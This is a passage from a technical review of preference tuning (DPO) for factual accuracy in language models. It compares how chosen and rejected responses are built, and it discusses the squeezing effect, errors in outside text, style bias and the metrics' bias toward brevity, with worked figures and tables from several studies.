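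The effect depends on how the injected error is written. If only the city differs between the two responses, the upward and downward pushes act in the same context at that word, so no squeezing occurs there. In KnowTuning's example about Marsh, the two responses share only her name at the start, so nearly every later word has a different context. The upward push may still carry over between similar contexts, such as "a botanist born in" and "Elena Marsh was born in", and offset some of the squeezing.

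Later papers connect the squeezing effect to improbable rejected text. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that a model's own samples suffer less from squeezing because they tend to come from regions where the model is confident. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies vision-language models, says that squeezing occurs when the rejected response is an "easy negative". *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that an optimizer designed to avoid sharply curved parts of the loss also reduces squeezing.

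Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to make the rejected responses more probable before DPO. They added these responses to the supervised fine-tuning data for a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, then ran DPO as usual. Before DPO, the model's answers were slightly worse than those of a model fine-tuned without them, winning about 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, they won 69% with GPT-3.5 as judge and 60% with Claude 3 Haiku.

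FactTune-FS includes a similar step, since its supervised stage trains on all the sampled answers, good and bad. With injected errors, the remedy would first train the model to say that Marsh was born in Cardiff, and DPO would then have to undo this. The comparisons measured which answers the judges preferred, so they do not show that weaker squeezing reduces factual errors.

### Can DPO learn text that the model would never write?

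The squeezing effect concerns improbable rejected text. Yang and colleagues make a stronger claim about improbable chosen text, which is that DPO cannot learn it. Their argument starts from the goal behind DPO, which is to maximise the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

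If the reference model's probability for a response approaches zero while the trained model's stays positive, the divergence approaches infinity. Yang and colleagues conclude that no model trained on this objective can learn such a response.

But the divergence is infinite only if the reference probability is exactly zero, and a softmax over finite logits never gives zero. If training raises a word's probability from one in a million to one half and scales the other words' probabilities down in proportion, the divergence is 6.2. If the word starts at one in a trillion, which is one in a million squared, the divergence is 13.1, only about twice as large.

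The argument is still partly true. The best model under this goal scales each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. If $\beta=0.1$ and one response has a reward of 1 while all the others have a reward of 0, that response becomes about 22,000 times more probable. This would raise its probability from one in a million to about 2%, or from one in a trillion to about two in 100 million. Very improbable text therefore remains very improbable unless its reward is much higher or $\beta$ is smaller.

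However, DPO training does not have to stop at that optimum. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) points out that the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens, while the reward-based objective sets a finite gap. According to *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), training on a fixed set of pairs constrains the model to stay close to the reference model only on the responses in the data. The overall divergence can still grow without limit, so this constraint does not keep DPO away from off-policy text.

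Yang and colleagues' second argument concerns the weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$, which starts at 0.5 for every pair. They say that one training step on an off-policy chosen response can raise its log-ratio so much that the weight drops towards zero while the response is still too improbable for the model to produce.

The weight can fall much further for a long text than for a single word. Raising a word's probability from one in a million to one half increases its log-ratio by 13.1. With $\beta=0.1$ and no change in the rejected response, the weight is then still 0.21, so DPO can learn the word. If a whole biography has a log-probability 100 below that of the model's typical biographies, closing that gap would reduce the weight to about 0.00005, and training on the pair would almost stop long before the gap closed.

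However, factuality tuning only has to make "Leeds" more probable in sentences the model writes itself, not make the model reproduce a whole biography. Training on an off-policy biography might make "Leeds" more probable only after wording the model would never use, so the biography's value depends on how well the fact carries over to the model's own wording.

Yang and colleagues also criticise injected errors, arguing that training on them neither identifies the model's own errors nor makes them much less probable. They are right that pushing down an injected error does little to push down the model's own, but they overlook the effect of raising the chosen answer. In the birthplace example, the injected pair cut York's probability by about half because it raised that of Leeds. Yang and colleagues support their position with experiments on vision-language models, but those experiments vary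 more than the source of the errors.

### Errors that sampling seldom isolates

The argument for training on the model's own errors favours sampling only if one response in the pair contains the error and the other doesn't. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that sampled pairs cannot effectively address an error that appears in both responses, which happens often when the model makes the error almost every time.

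If a fraction $f$ of the model's responses contain a particular error, the chance that $n$ independent samples include at least one response with it and at least one without it is

$$1-f^n-(1-f)^n.$$

The table gives this chance for the numbers of samples that FLAME, FactTune-FS and Mask-DPO use per prompt.

| Share of responses with the error | 4 samples | 10 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
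| 30% | 75.2% | 97.2% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 65.1% | 96.6% |
| 99% | 3.9% | 9.6% | 27.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 3.2% |

Ten samples are plenty for an error like York in the first example, which occurs 30% of the time. If an error occurs in 99% of responses, it takes 69 samples to have an even chance of finding a response without it, and 299 to have a 95% chance.

Sampling a response without the stubborn error does not guarantee that training will correct it. Suppose one of ten biographies lacks the error. If FactTune-FS forms all 45 pairs, only nine include that biography, and a method that pairs only the best and worst samples may leave it out entirely. The biography's ranking depends on all its claims, so a few other mistakes can make it the rejected response, and DPO then favours the text with the error. The biography may also lack the error only because it never mentions where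 Marsh was born, in which case the pair gives the model no evidence that the answer is Leeds.

A pair made by editing avoids this problem because one response always states the truth and the other a falsehood. This is true both of corrected pairs, such as "Leeds" chosen over "York", and of injected-error pairs, such as "Leeds" chosen over "Cardiff".

Suppose a model gives York a probability of 0.99 and the correct answer, Leeds, 0.005, and that the logits again move independently. To make Leeds as probable as York when York is the rejected answer, training has to raise Leeds's logit and lower York's by about 2.6 each. When the rejected answer is an injected error, Cardiff, Leeds's logit alone has to rise by 5.3. The injected pair is half as efficient, but it still teaches the model the correct answer, whereas ten samples would probably all give York, leaving no correct answer to prefer.

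Correcting the model's own text requires finding its errors. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) studied the use of a model's answers as rejected responses without checking them. Their model had already trained on documents about the relevant facts, and the chosen responses were reference answers. About two thirds of the rejected answers were correct, so DPO often lowered the probability of true statements. Standard DPO on these pairs did not improve accuracy, but accuracy improved when they used a language model to identify the correct rejected answers and reversed the preference in those pairs.

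## What happens when the chosen response is a corrected or outside text?

Text from outside the model can state facts missing from the model's own samples, so it could teach the model something that ranking those samples cannot. But in a small experiment that preceded FLAME, training a model to prefer more accurate outside text made it much less accurate. Later papers give conflicting explanations for this, and one experiment with similar pairs had the opposite result.

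### FLAME's pilot study

Lin and colleagues ran this pilot study on Llama-2 7B. The only task was writing biographies, with 500 people for training and 183 for testing. Five of the 500 were used as examples in the prompt, and the pre-trained model wrote ten biographies of each of the other 495. It then wrote ten more of each person with retrieved Wikipedia passages in the prompt. Retrieval raised the model's precision on the test people from 39.1% to 55.4%.

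The researchers made two kinds of preference pairs from these texts. In one, they ranked the model's own biographies by FActScore, as in FactTune-FS. In the other, they always preferred a biography written with retrieval to one the model wrote unaided.

| Training | Chosen text, or text to imitate | Rejected text | Precision | Correct / incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Model's own | None | 37.9% | 13.4 / 21.8 |
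| SFT | Retrieval-written | None | 35.7% | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO | Model's own, higher score | Model's own, lower score | 41.6% | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO | Retrieval-written | Model's own | 23.5% | 12.7 / 34.9 |

Training on pairs of the model's own samples raised precision by 3.7 points over SFT on its own text, while training on pairs that preferred retrieval-written text lowered it by 12.2 points from SFT on that text. The model trained on the retrieval pairs kept most of its correct claims but added 11 incorrect ones per biography. It wrote about 48 claims per biography, while biographies of the test people contained only about 35 when written with retrieval and 36 when written without it, so the model was not just copying the length of the chosen texts.

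Lin and colleagues think the likely cause is that the retrieved passages contain facts the model has not learned, so training on them makes it more likely to output unfamiliar information. Suppose a chosen biography says that Elena Marsh, the invented botanist, studied at Manchester, which the model has not learned. It can still lower its loss over many such pairs by learning that a botanist's biography names a university. It will then name a university when asked about another obscure botanist, and the university will probably be wrong.

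The SFT results complicate this explanation, because imitating the same unfamiliar facts lowered the score by only 2.2 points. One possible reason is that DPO trains on the difference between two texts. If unfamiliar detail is the most reliable difference between the retrieval-written biographies and the model's own, DPO will specifically strengthen the model's tendency to produce it, while SFT spreads its effect over every word. But the two kinds of text may also differ in style, which the pilot study did not control. In addition, about 45% of the claims in the retrieval-written biographies were unsupported, and no fact-checker confirmed that the chosen text in each pair was the better one.

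### Does training on unfamiliar facts teach a model to guess?

The clearest support for this explanation comes from Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They propose that a model which cannot learn the right answer to each unfamiliar question instead learns a "blind guess", the single distribution of answers that minimises its total loss on all of them:

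$$P_{\mathrm{unf}}(y)=\arg\min_{P(y)}\sum_{(x_i,s_i)\in\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{unf}}}\mathcal{L}\big(P(y),s_i\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $x_i$ is a question and $s_i$ is its training target. The guess does not depend on the question. When the model is later given an unfamiliar question, it defaults to this distribution.

To test the idea, they trained Llama-2 7B on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In one run, the targets for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, while the targets for familiar questions were spread evenly across all four letters. On new questions, the model's answers moved towards an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar. In a trivia experiment, they labelled only the unfamiliar questions "I don't know", and the model learned to give that answer mostly to unfamiliar questions.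 It did not learn this when they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels without regard to familiarity.

Kang and colleagues found a related pattern in long answers. They used FActScore labels to train two reward models, which predict how factual a text is. One was trained on GPT-3.5's answers and the other on answers from Llama-2 7B, the model being tuned. GPT-3.5's answers included true facts that Llama-2 had not learned, so the first reward model came to give high scores to unfamiliar claims. Reinforcement learning raised the share of true facts in biographies from 47% to 53% with the first reward model and to 64% with the second. For summaries of book and film plots, the share rose from 45% to 54% with the first and to 80% with the second. This shows that outside text can make tuning less effective even when its labels are accurate, although the study did not test DPO.

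Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured how much unknown facts harm a model that learns them by SFT. They put each question to the model PaLM 2-S with ten different prompts and counted a fact as unknown if no answer was ever correct, even after 16 random samples per prompt. The model learned unknown facts slowly. When training stopped at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference. After 50 passes, they had done clear damage. A linear fit summarises the pattern:

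$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{unknown}}}{|D|}.$$

$N_{\mathrm{known}}$ and $N_{\mathrm{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown training facts that the model has learned to reproduce, $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and accuracy on new questions is in percent. Learning an unknown fact therefore lowered accuracy by about as much as learning a known one raised it.

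This may explain why SFT on retrieval-written text did so little harm in the pilot study. FLAME's listed settings of 500 steps with 32 examples each would amount to about three passes through 4,950 biographies. But even a few passes can do harm. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used three passes in its main experiments, with invented people who each had a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. When every training fact of one kind was new, such as every university, accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half. Even a small number of new facts did serious harm if the training data contained no known facts of the same kind. The models also paid less attention to the person's name in the question. Adding a few known facts late in training restored that attention and much of the accuracy.

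Other evidence suggests a different mechanism. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other facts it already knew before training peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. They then taught the model invented facts about two kinds of names. Facts about city-like names such as "Bergadena" made it forget facts about real cities. Facts about random strings such as "Loc_fcfb42" caused almost no forgetting, even with a million of them. If the model had just learned to guess, both kinds of names should have done similar harm. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts that have similar internal representations.

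A penalty that kept the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier copy of itself reduced the loss from 15 points to about 2. The model still learned nearly as many new facts, so learning unfamiliar facts does not have to cause errors. DPO's reference model has a similar purpose, but it constrains the model much more loosely outside the training pairs.

Interference explains how a model starts giving wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. But in the pilot study, DPO on retrieval-written text removed only 0.8 correct claims per biography while adding 11.2 incorrect ones, which fits learned guessing better than forgetting. It is still unclear whether the model learned to guess from the unfamiliar facts or from something else about the chosen texts.

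### EVER: repairing each sentence before writing the next

Outside evidence can also be used to repair a model's text. Kang, Ni and Yao (2023), in *EVER*, designed a procedure that repairs a biography while the model is writing it:

1. **Write.** The model writes one sentence.
2. **Check.** It picks out details such as dates, places and jobs and turns each into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is Shin Jea-hwan an artistic gymnast?" It answers each question with "True", "False" or "Not Enough Information", using either search results or its own knowledge.
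3. **Repair.** It corrects details that the evidence contradicts. If the evidence neither supports nor contradicts a detail, it rewrites the whole sentence.
4. **Check again.** If a detail still lacks evidence, the sentence gets a "not sure" warning. The model then writes the next sentence.

Early repair is meant to prevent one false statement from leading to others. For preference tuning, the repaired biography is the chosen response, and 20 separate, unrepaired samples about the same person are the rejected responses. The responses in these pairs differ much more than those in the corrected pair about Marsh, where only one year changed, because the text after the first repair can diverge from every rejected sample.

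The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10,000 pairs and tested it on the same 183 people as the pilot study. The table also gives the precision of each kind of chosen text, measured on biographies of those people.

| Chosen responses | Precision of that kind of text | Precision after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | – | 36.8% |
| Model's own samples, ranked by FActScore (FactTune-FS) | not reported | 45.4% |
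| Repaired from the model's own knowledge | 46.7% | 47.3% |
| Retrieval-written, not repaired | 79.4% | 50.2% |
| Written without retrieval, repaired from search results | 76.9% | 52.8% |
| Retrieval-written and repaired from search results | 86.4% | 53.9% |

All the chosen texts that used outside evidence led to better results than FactTune-FS, but the tuned models were less accurate than the texts themselves. The tuned model matched the accuracy of its chosen texts when the repairs came from its own knowledge, but fell 24 to 33 points short when they came from search results. This would make sense if DPO mainly helped the model use facts it already knew, because a search result about one person contains little information about the next. The comparison reports only precision, so shorter answers or more cautious wording could explain some of the gains.

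### Why do EVER and FLAME disagree?

Sentence-by-sentence repair cannot be the main reason for EVER's gain. In its experiment, plain retrieval-written text, the kind that worsened results so much in FLAME's pilot study, raised precision by 13.4 points. Repair added only another 2.6 to 3.7 points.

The two studies differ in several other ways:

- **Accuracy of the chosen text.** Retrieval improved precision by 16 points in the pilot study and by 43 points in EVER. If almost half of the claims in the chosen biographies are unsupported, DPO rewards many errors along with the facts. In EVER, the retrieval-written text was wrong about a fifth of the time.
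- **Starting model.** FLAME's pilot study started from a pre-trained model that had learned to write biographies from a few thousand examples. EVER used a chat model that Meta had already trained extensively on outside text and human preferences, so further outside text may have changed its habits less.
- **Fact-checker.** Both studies used FActScore but with different judging models, so their percentages are not directly comparable. This is unlikely to explain why precision fell by 12 points in one study and rose by 13 in the other.

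The difference in how accurate the chosen texts were seems the most plausible explanation, but neither study varied accuracy while holding the starting model fixed. The pilot study therefore shows that preferring more accurate outside text can backfire, while EVER's results suggest that it doesn't always.

### What a minimal repair holds constant

A minimal edit corrects the errors but keeps the facts that were already right, the order of topics, most of the wording, and roughly the same length and tone. A full rewrite by a stronger model changes all of these at once, so the corrected errors account for a smaller share of what DPO can learn from the pair.

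*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* tests how much it matters that the chosen answer is a revision of the rejected one. In its revision method, Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), GPT-4 Turbo revises Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers, and each revision is paired with the original as the rejected response. The control condition, Stronger Preferred, also uses Llama's answers as the rejected responses, but GPT-4 Turbo writes each chosen answer from scratch. Another dataset pairs Llama's own samples, ranked by GPT-4 Turbo.

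All three datasets use the same 32,000 prompts. The next table shows how much scores changed after DPO, measured on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Each change is an average over 18 passes through the data. The overlap is the number of distinct words or word pieces that both responses contain, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Pairs | Overlap | June 2024 version | August 2024 version |
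|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer and its revision (CLAIR) | 43% | −1.7 | +2.8 |
| Two of the model's own answers, ranked | 39% | +0.6 | +2.7 |
| Model's answer and a new GPT-4 Turbo answer | 24% | −6.9 | −4.4 |

A stronger model supplied the chosen text in both the first and last rows, but only the full rewrites lowered the score on both versions. SFT on the same GPT-4 Turbo answers raised the score slightly, by 0.5 and 2.7 points. This resembles FLAME's pilot study, in which outside text did far more harm in DPO pairs than in SFT.

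With DPO, however, the revised answers did not clearly beat ranked samples. They did so with two other losses, and by the widest margin with APO-zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}}=-\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w)\big)+\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_l)\big).$$

Unlike DPO, APO-zero directly rewards making the chosen response more probable, which helps when that response is better than what the model usually writes. With this loss, CLAIR's average gains were 2.9 and 4.4 points, compared with 0.0 and 2.2 for ranked samples. These scores are only indirect evidence about errors in biographies, because they come from MixEval-Hard, which also covers mathematics and reasoning.

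Even a small edit can produce a text that is improbable under the model. In CLAIR, the rejected answers were more probable than their revisions both before and after training. Yang and colleagues therefore add supervised fine-tuning between correction and DPO.

### When the model half knows the repaired fact

Minimal repair keeps most of the wording, but it can still introduce unfamiliar facts. Changing the date of Marsh's moss atlas from 1941 to 1938 and adding that she studied at Manchester are both small edits. In the earlier example, the model gave 1938 six times out of 20 and 1941 five times, so the first repair favours an answer the model already gives. If the model never generates "Manchester", training on the second repair teaches it something new.

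Gekhman and colleagues compared training on facts that PaLM 2-S could recall with varying reliability. In the table, "usual answer" means the model's most probable answer to a prompt, generated without random sampling.

| Training facts | Accuracy at the best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Usual answer always correct | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Usual answer correct with some prompts | 43.6% | 43.2% |
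| Correct only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Never correct | 37.5% | 25.8% |

Facts half known to the model were the best training data. Training on them instead of on facts well known to the model raised accuracy on other half-known facts from 60.1% to 69.9% and hardly changed accuracy on well-known ones. Facts that the model got right only in occasional random samples were less useful and did harm in long training runs.

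This suggests that the builder of corrected pairs could ask the model the relevant question with several prompts before accepting a repair. If the model's usual answer is sometimes right, the chosen response should state the correct fact. If it is never right, the chosen response could leave out the claim. Another of their experiments offers some support for leaving out such claims. They replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know", and the model then answered about 59% of the test questions, with 61.8% of those answers correct. Longer training did not lower this accuracy, whereas accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8% with the original labels. These experiments used SFT on short questions, so applying this rule to DPO on biographies is an extrapolation.

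### Style-Debiased DPO

About two thirds of the rejected answers in the pairs that Yamamoto and Kawahara studied were correct. These were Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own answers to questions about 265 long articles, and most differed from the reference answers only in features such as length, format and phrasing, so standard DPO taught the model to avoid its own style.

Their remedy, Style-Debiased DPO (SD-DPO), starts with a judge model that scores each rejected answer for factual agreement from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, the answer counts as wrong and the pair keeps its usual order. Otherwise, SD-DPO swaps the two responses, so that training favours the model's own correct answer over the reference. Let $p$ be the share of pairs with a wrong rejected answer and $m$ the gap between the log-ratios before any swap. The loss for one pair is

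$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SD}}=\begin{cases}-\log\sigma(\beta m) & \text{if the rejected answer is wrong,}\\[4pt]-w\log\sigma(-\beta m) & \text{if it is correct,}\end{cases}\qquad w=\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The weight $w$ makes the two groups cancel each other's effect on style. Before the first step, $m=0$, so every pair has the same training weight apart from $w$. If the style difference is the same in every pair, the pairs in normal order push towards the reference style with total strength $p$, and the swapped pairs push back with total strength $(1-p)w$. The two strengths are equal when $w=p/(1-p)$.

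In Yamamoto and Kawahara's example, two of five pairs contain a factual error, so $p=0.4$ and the weight is $w=2/3$. The total push on style is $2(1)+3(-2/3)=0$, while the two factual corrections remain. If the swapped pairs were dropped instead, the model would still learn the difference in style from the remaining pairs. For the pairs about the articles, $p$ was about 0.33, which gives a weight of 0.49.

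The model answered multiple-choice questions about the articles from memory. The table shows the best result from each training run:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 56.2% |
| Standard DPO, settings from the original DPO paper | 52.8% |
| Standard DPO, best settings, most correct rejected answers removed | 56.5% |
| SamPO, a variant of DPO that corrects for length | 57.3% |
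| SD-DPO | 59.2% |

Correcting for length alone produced just over a third of SD-DPO's gain, so length was only part of the problem. SD-DPO's best results averaged 58.6% over three runs with different random seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points.

It is less clear how much of this came from swapping the pairs. Yamamoto and Kawahara report that accuracy drops from 59.2% to 55.8% without the swap, but the run without it used twice the learning rate, at which the full method reached only 56.6%. Better evidence comes from standard DPO with correct rejected answers filtered out. Across nine combinations of filter strength and learning rate, it never beat the starting model by more than 0.6 points.

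The contrast was larger in a test about facts that change over time, where the model had to give the old or new fact depending on the period in the question. Only 14.8% of the rejected answers were wrong, so the weight was 0.17. Standard DPO lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 73.8%, while SD-DPO raised it to 98.2%. These figures come from a single random seed, and GPT-5 mini judged both the training pairs and the final answers.

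Biographies pose a further problem, because a long response is rarely entirely right or entirely wrong. Sample A about Marsh contained four true claims and one wrong year. If the judge gave it a factual agreement of 0.8, SD-DPO would swap the pair and make the wrong year more probable. A version for long answers would have to judge and swap individual claims or sentences.

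## Do fact-checked pairs teach accuracy or brevity?

A pair ranked by precision can teach a model to write less as well as to make fewer errors. Suppose response A contains 20 claims, 14 of them supported, and response B contains 8 claims, 7 of them supported. B has the higher precision, 0.875 against 0.70, so it becomes the chosen response, although it contains only half as many supported claims. F1@K with $K$ at 20 reverses the order, giving A 0.70 and B 0.50. The two responses tie at $K=9$, and B scores higher at smaller $K$.

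The FAITH method, which Amatya and colleagues tested alongside four others, is an extreme case of brevity. Its model had the highest precision on biographies, 37.4%, because its answers were only a few words long, with an average of 0.4 supported claims. But it had the lowest F1@K.

### Why the shorter answer tends to win

Short answers are more precise even when nobody has trained the model for accuracy. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and varied only the requested length. Precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. Precision fell less, from 98.1% to 96.9%, for descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus.

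To find the cause, Zhao and colleagues tested whether early errors lead to later ones. They put errors into the first sentence of each biography, such as a wrong birth date for Harrison Ford, and let the model continue. The later sentences were about as precise as without the added errors, at 91.2% against 90.8%. The amount of preceding text did not matter either. But precision fell faster when the model kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several. The researchers conclude that the model runs out of high-confidence facts and turns to less certain ones.

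The less certain facts can still be mostly right. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, the extra 400 words in the longest biographies have a precision of

$$\frac{5(90.5)-94.5}{4}=89.5\%.$$

Ranking by precision would still mean choosing the 100-word biography and rejecting the 500-word one. The four-point difference is small compared with the gains from FactTune-FS, but the 7-billion-parameter models in those experiments store less factual knowledge than GPT-4o and probably have fewer reliable facts to fill a long answer.

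DPO can learn this preference for short answers directly. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, analyse a simplified model that scores a response by a weighted sum of its features. Let $\Delta\phi$ be the list of differences between the chosen and rejected responses, one for each feature. At the start of training, the gradient with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\Delta\phi].$$

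If the number of claims is a feature and chosen responses contain fewer claims on average, the first training step lowers the weight on that feature. Adding pairs from the same source does not help, because the average difference stays the same. Even when the averages are equal, DPO can still train the model to use length as a substitute for accuracy if the chosen response is shorter mainly in pairs with a large difference in accuracy.

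### Claim counts in FactTune and FLAME

In the FactTune preprint's biography results, this effect is much clearer for confidence-ranked pairs than for fact-checked ones. The F1@20 values below are calculated from Tian and colleagues' average claim counts, as if these were counts from single answers.

| Model and training | Claims per biography | Correct claims | Precision | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
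| Llama-1, SFT | 25.9 | 13.78 | 56.8% | 0.60 |
| Llama-1, confidence-ranked | 13.5 | 10.59 | 78.3% | 0.63 |
| Llama-1, fact-checked | 18.6 | 14.81 | 81.2% | 0.77 |
| Llama-2, SFT | 17.4 | 12.19 | 70.1% | 0.65 |
| Llama-2, confidence-ranked | 13.4 | 11.31 | 84.6% | 0.68 |
| Llama-2, fact-checked | 19.1 | 17.06 | 89.5% | 0.87 |

Confidence ranking cut Llama-1's errors by three quarters, but it also cut correct claims by almost a quarter. It raised precision by 21.5 points but F1@20 by only 3, while fact-checking raised precision by 24 points and F1@20 by 17. With $K$ at 10, all the models would have full recall, and confidence ranking would again look almost as good as fact-checking.

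FactTune-FS was the only method Tian and colleagues compared that increased the number of correct claims and reduced errors on both tasks, which they call a "strict improvement". But training on its pairs also changed the model's style. GPT-4 judged the tuned Llama-1 model less conversational than the SFT model on 77.5% of 40 questions.

In FLAME, training on factuality pairs alone made biographies about 5% shorter but made answers on Alpaca Fact, a set of mixed fact-seeking questions, 23% longer. In the biographies, correct claims fell from 21.1 to 19.8 and incorrect ones from 26.8 to 23.9. On Alpaca Fact, correct claims rose slightly, from 16.7 to 17.5, while incorrect ones fell from 29.0 to 19.0. The Alpaca Fact answers thus contained more text but fewer claims, so matching the lengths of two responses does not guarantee that they make the same number of claims.

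### Length-matched pairs and a reward for detail

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* addresses the problem first in the choice of pairs and then in the reward. The researchers wanted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason at length before answering fact-seeking questions. They had a larger model write 7,000 prompts, using real user questions and LongFact questions as examples.

For the SFT stage, they sampled ten responses to each of 3,000 prompts, scored them with VeriScore, and trained on the most precise one. For DPO, they sampled ten responses to each of the other 4,000 prompts. They had found that the more factual response in a pair tends to be shorter, because it lacks the false statements, and that DPO exploits this by making answers much shorter. They therefore required the two responses to satisfy

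$$P_w-P_l>0.1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\left|1-\frac{\ell_w}{\ell_l}\right|\le0.1,$$

where $P$ is precision, $\ell$ is length, and the subscripts $w$ and $l$ again mark the chosen and rejected responses. Among the pairs that passed, they kept the one with the largest difference in precision. About 3,700 prompts had a suitable pair, so the filters removed less than a tenth of them.

The last method was online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps writing new answers during training. For each prompt, it writes four, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The reward is $-1$ if the response has the wrong format. Otherwise it is

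$$r(x,y)=\frac{S}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu J.$$

The first term is approximately precision, and the second rewards detail. $J$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's answer and 0 otherwise. This term is meant to stop the model from padding its answers with true but irrelevant claims. To make the reward fast enough for training, the researchers rewrote VeriScore to check a response in under five seconds instead of two minutes.

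The table shows averages over six test sets. GPT-4o judged how often each trained model's answer was better than the original model's.

| Model | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then online training | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

SFT on the most precise samples, with no limit on length, reduced the number of supported claims by a quarter. DPO on length-matched pairs then raised it above its original level. This is consistent with the length filter preventing shorter responses, but the comparison has no DPO run without the filter, and SFT also taught a new response format. The low win rate after DPO shows that matching lengths does not guarantee useful answers.

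The online model's main advantage over DPO was helpfulness, not precision. Some of that came from the reward, as runs with different terms show:

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported / unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 / 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 / 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance ($\mu=0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 / 10.8 | 54.4% |
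| All three ($\lambda=0.01$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 / 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 / 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model in the earlier table used the precision and relevance terms but not the detail term. With precision alone, online training's win rate was about 6 points above DPO's, and adding the relevance term raised it another 11 points.

Rewarding precision alone did not make the answers less detailed here, although the paper warns that it can. The 1 in the denominator may be part of the reason. Amatya and colleagues point out that it makes the first term grow with the number of claims when precision stays the same. If all the claims in an answer are correct, the term is 0.50 for one claim and 0.98 for 50.

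This effect is too weak to put response A ahead of B, since A earns 0.67 from the first term and B earns 0.78. Even with $\lambda=0.1$, B still leads 0.99 to 0.94 unless the judge prefers A. Without the judge, $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 0.18 for A to score higher.

### What the other corrections cost

Length matching limits how much the two responses differ in length, but not which one is longer. If the chosen response were 8% shorter in every pair, every pair would pass a filter that allows a 10% difference, and length would still identify the better response perfectly. A builder can avoid this by making the chosen response slightly shorter in half the pairs and slightly longer in the other half.

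**Ranking by F1@K** removes most of the preference for short answers, but can reward guessing. As long as the number of supported claims does not exceed $K$, the formula simplifies to

$$F_1@K=\frac{2S}{T+K}.$$

Adding a claim that has probability $p$ of being supported raises the expected score if

$$p>\frac{S}{T+K}=\frac{F_1@K}{2}.$$

For response A, this threshold is 0.35, whereas precision rises only if $p$ exceeds 0.70. Adding a claim to A can therefore raise its expected F1@20 even if the claim is more likely to be false than true. A larger $K$ lowers the threshold further. FactAlign labels an answer as good if its F1@100 is above the model's own average. Amatya and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before any such training, made 46 claims per LongFact answer, about 30.5 of them supported. Adding a claim with a 21% chance of being right to an answer like that would raise its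 expected F1@100.

In the earlier comparison with ACPO, FactAlign raised precision for both models, so it did not lead them to add large numbers of guesses. But a model can have a high F1 score and still make many errors. In *Beyond Precision* (2026), GPT-4o-mini had the highest F1 of the models tested on LongFact but the lowest precision.

The choice of $K$ is hard to justify because nobody can list every claim that an ideal biography should contain. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) avoids this by giving the model a list of claims to include and setting $K$ to the length of the list, but most questions don't come with such a list.

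**Equal claim counts** make the choice between precision and F1@K irrelevant. If two responses both make 20 claims, the one with more supported claims wins on both metrics, provided that neither has more than $K$. But requiring equal counts leaves fewer pairs to choose from. If the claim counts of ten samples follow a normal distribution with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4, only about 7% of the 45 possible pairs, or roughly three, would have equal counts.

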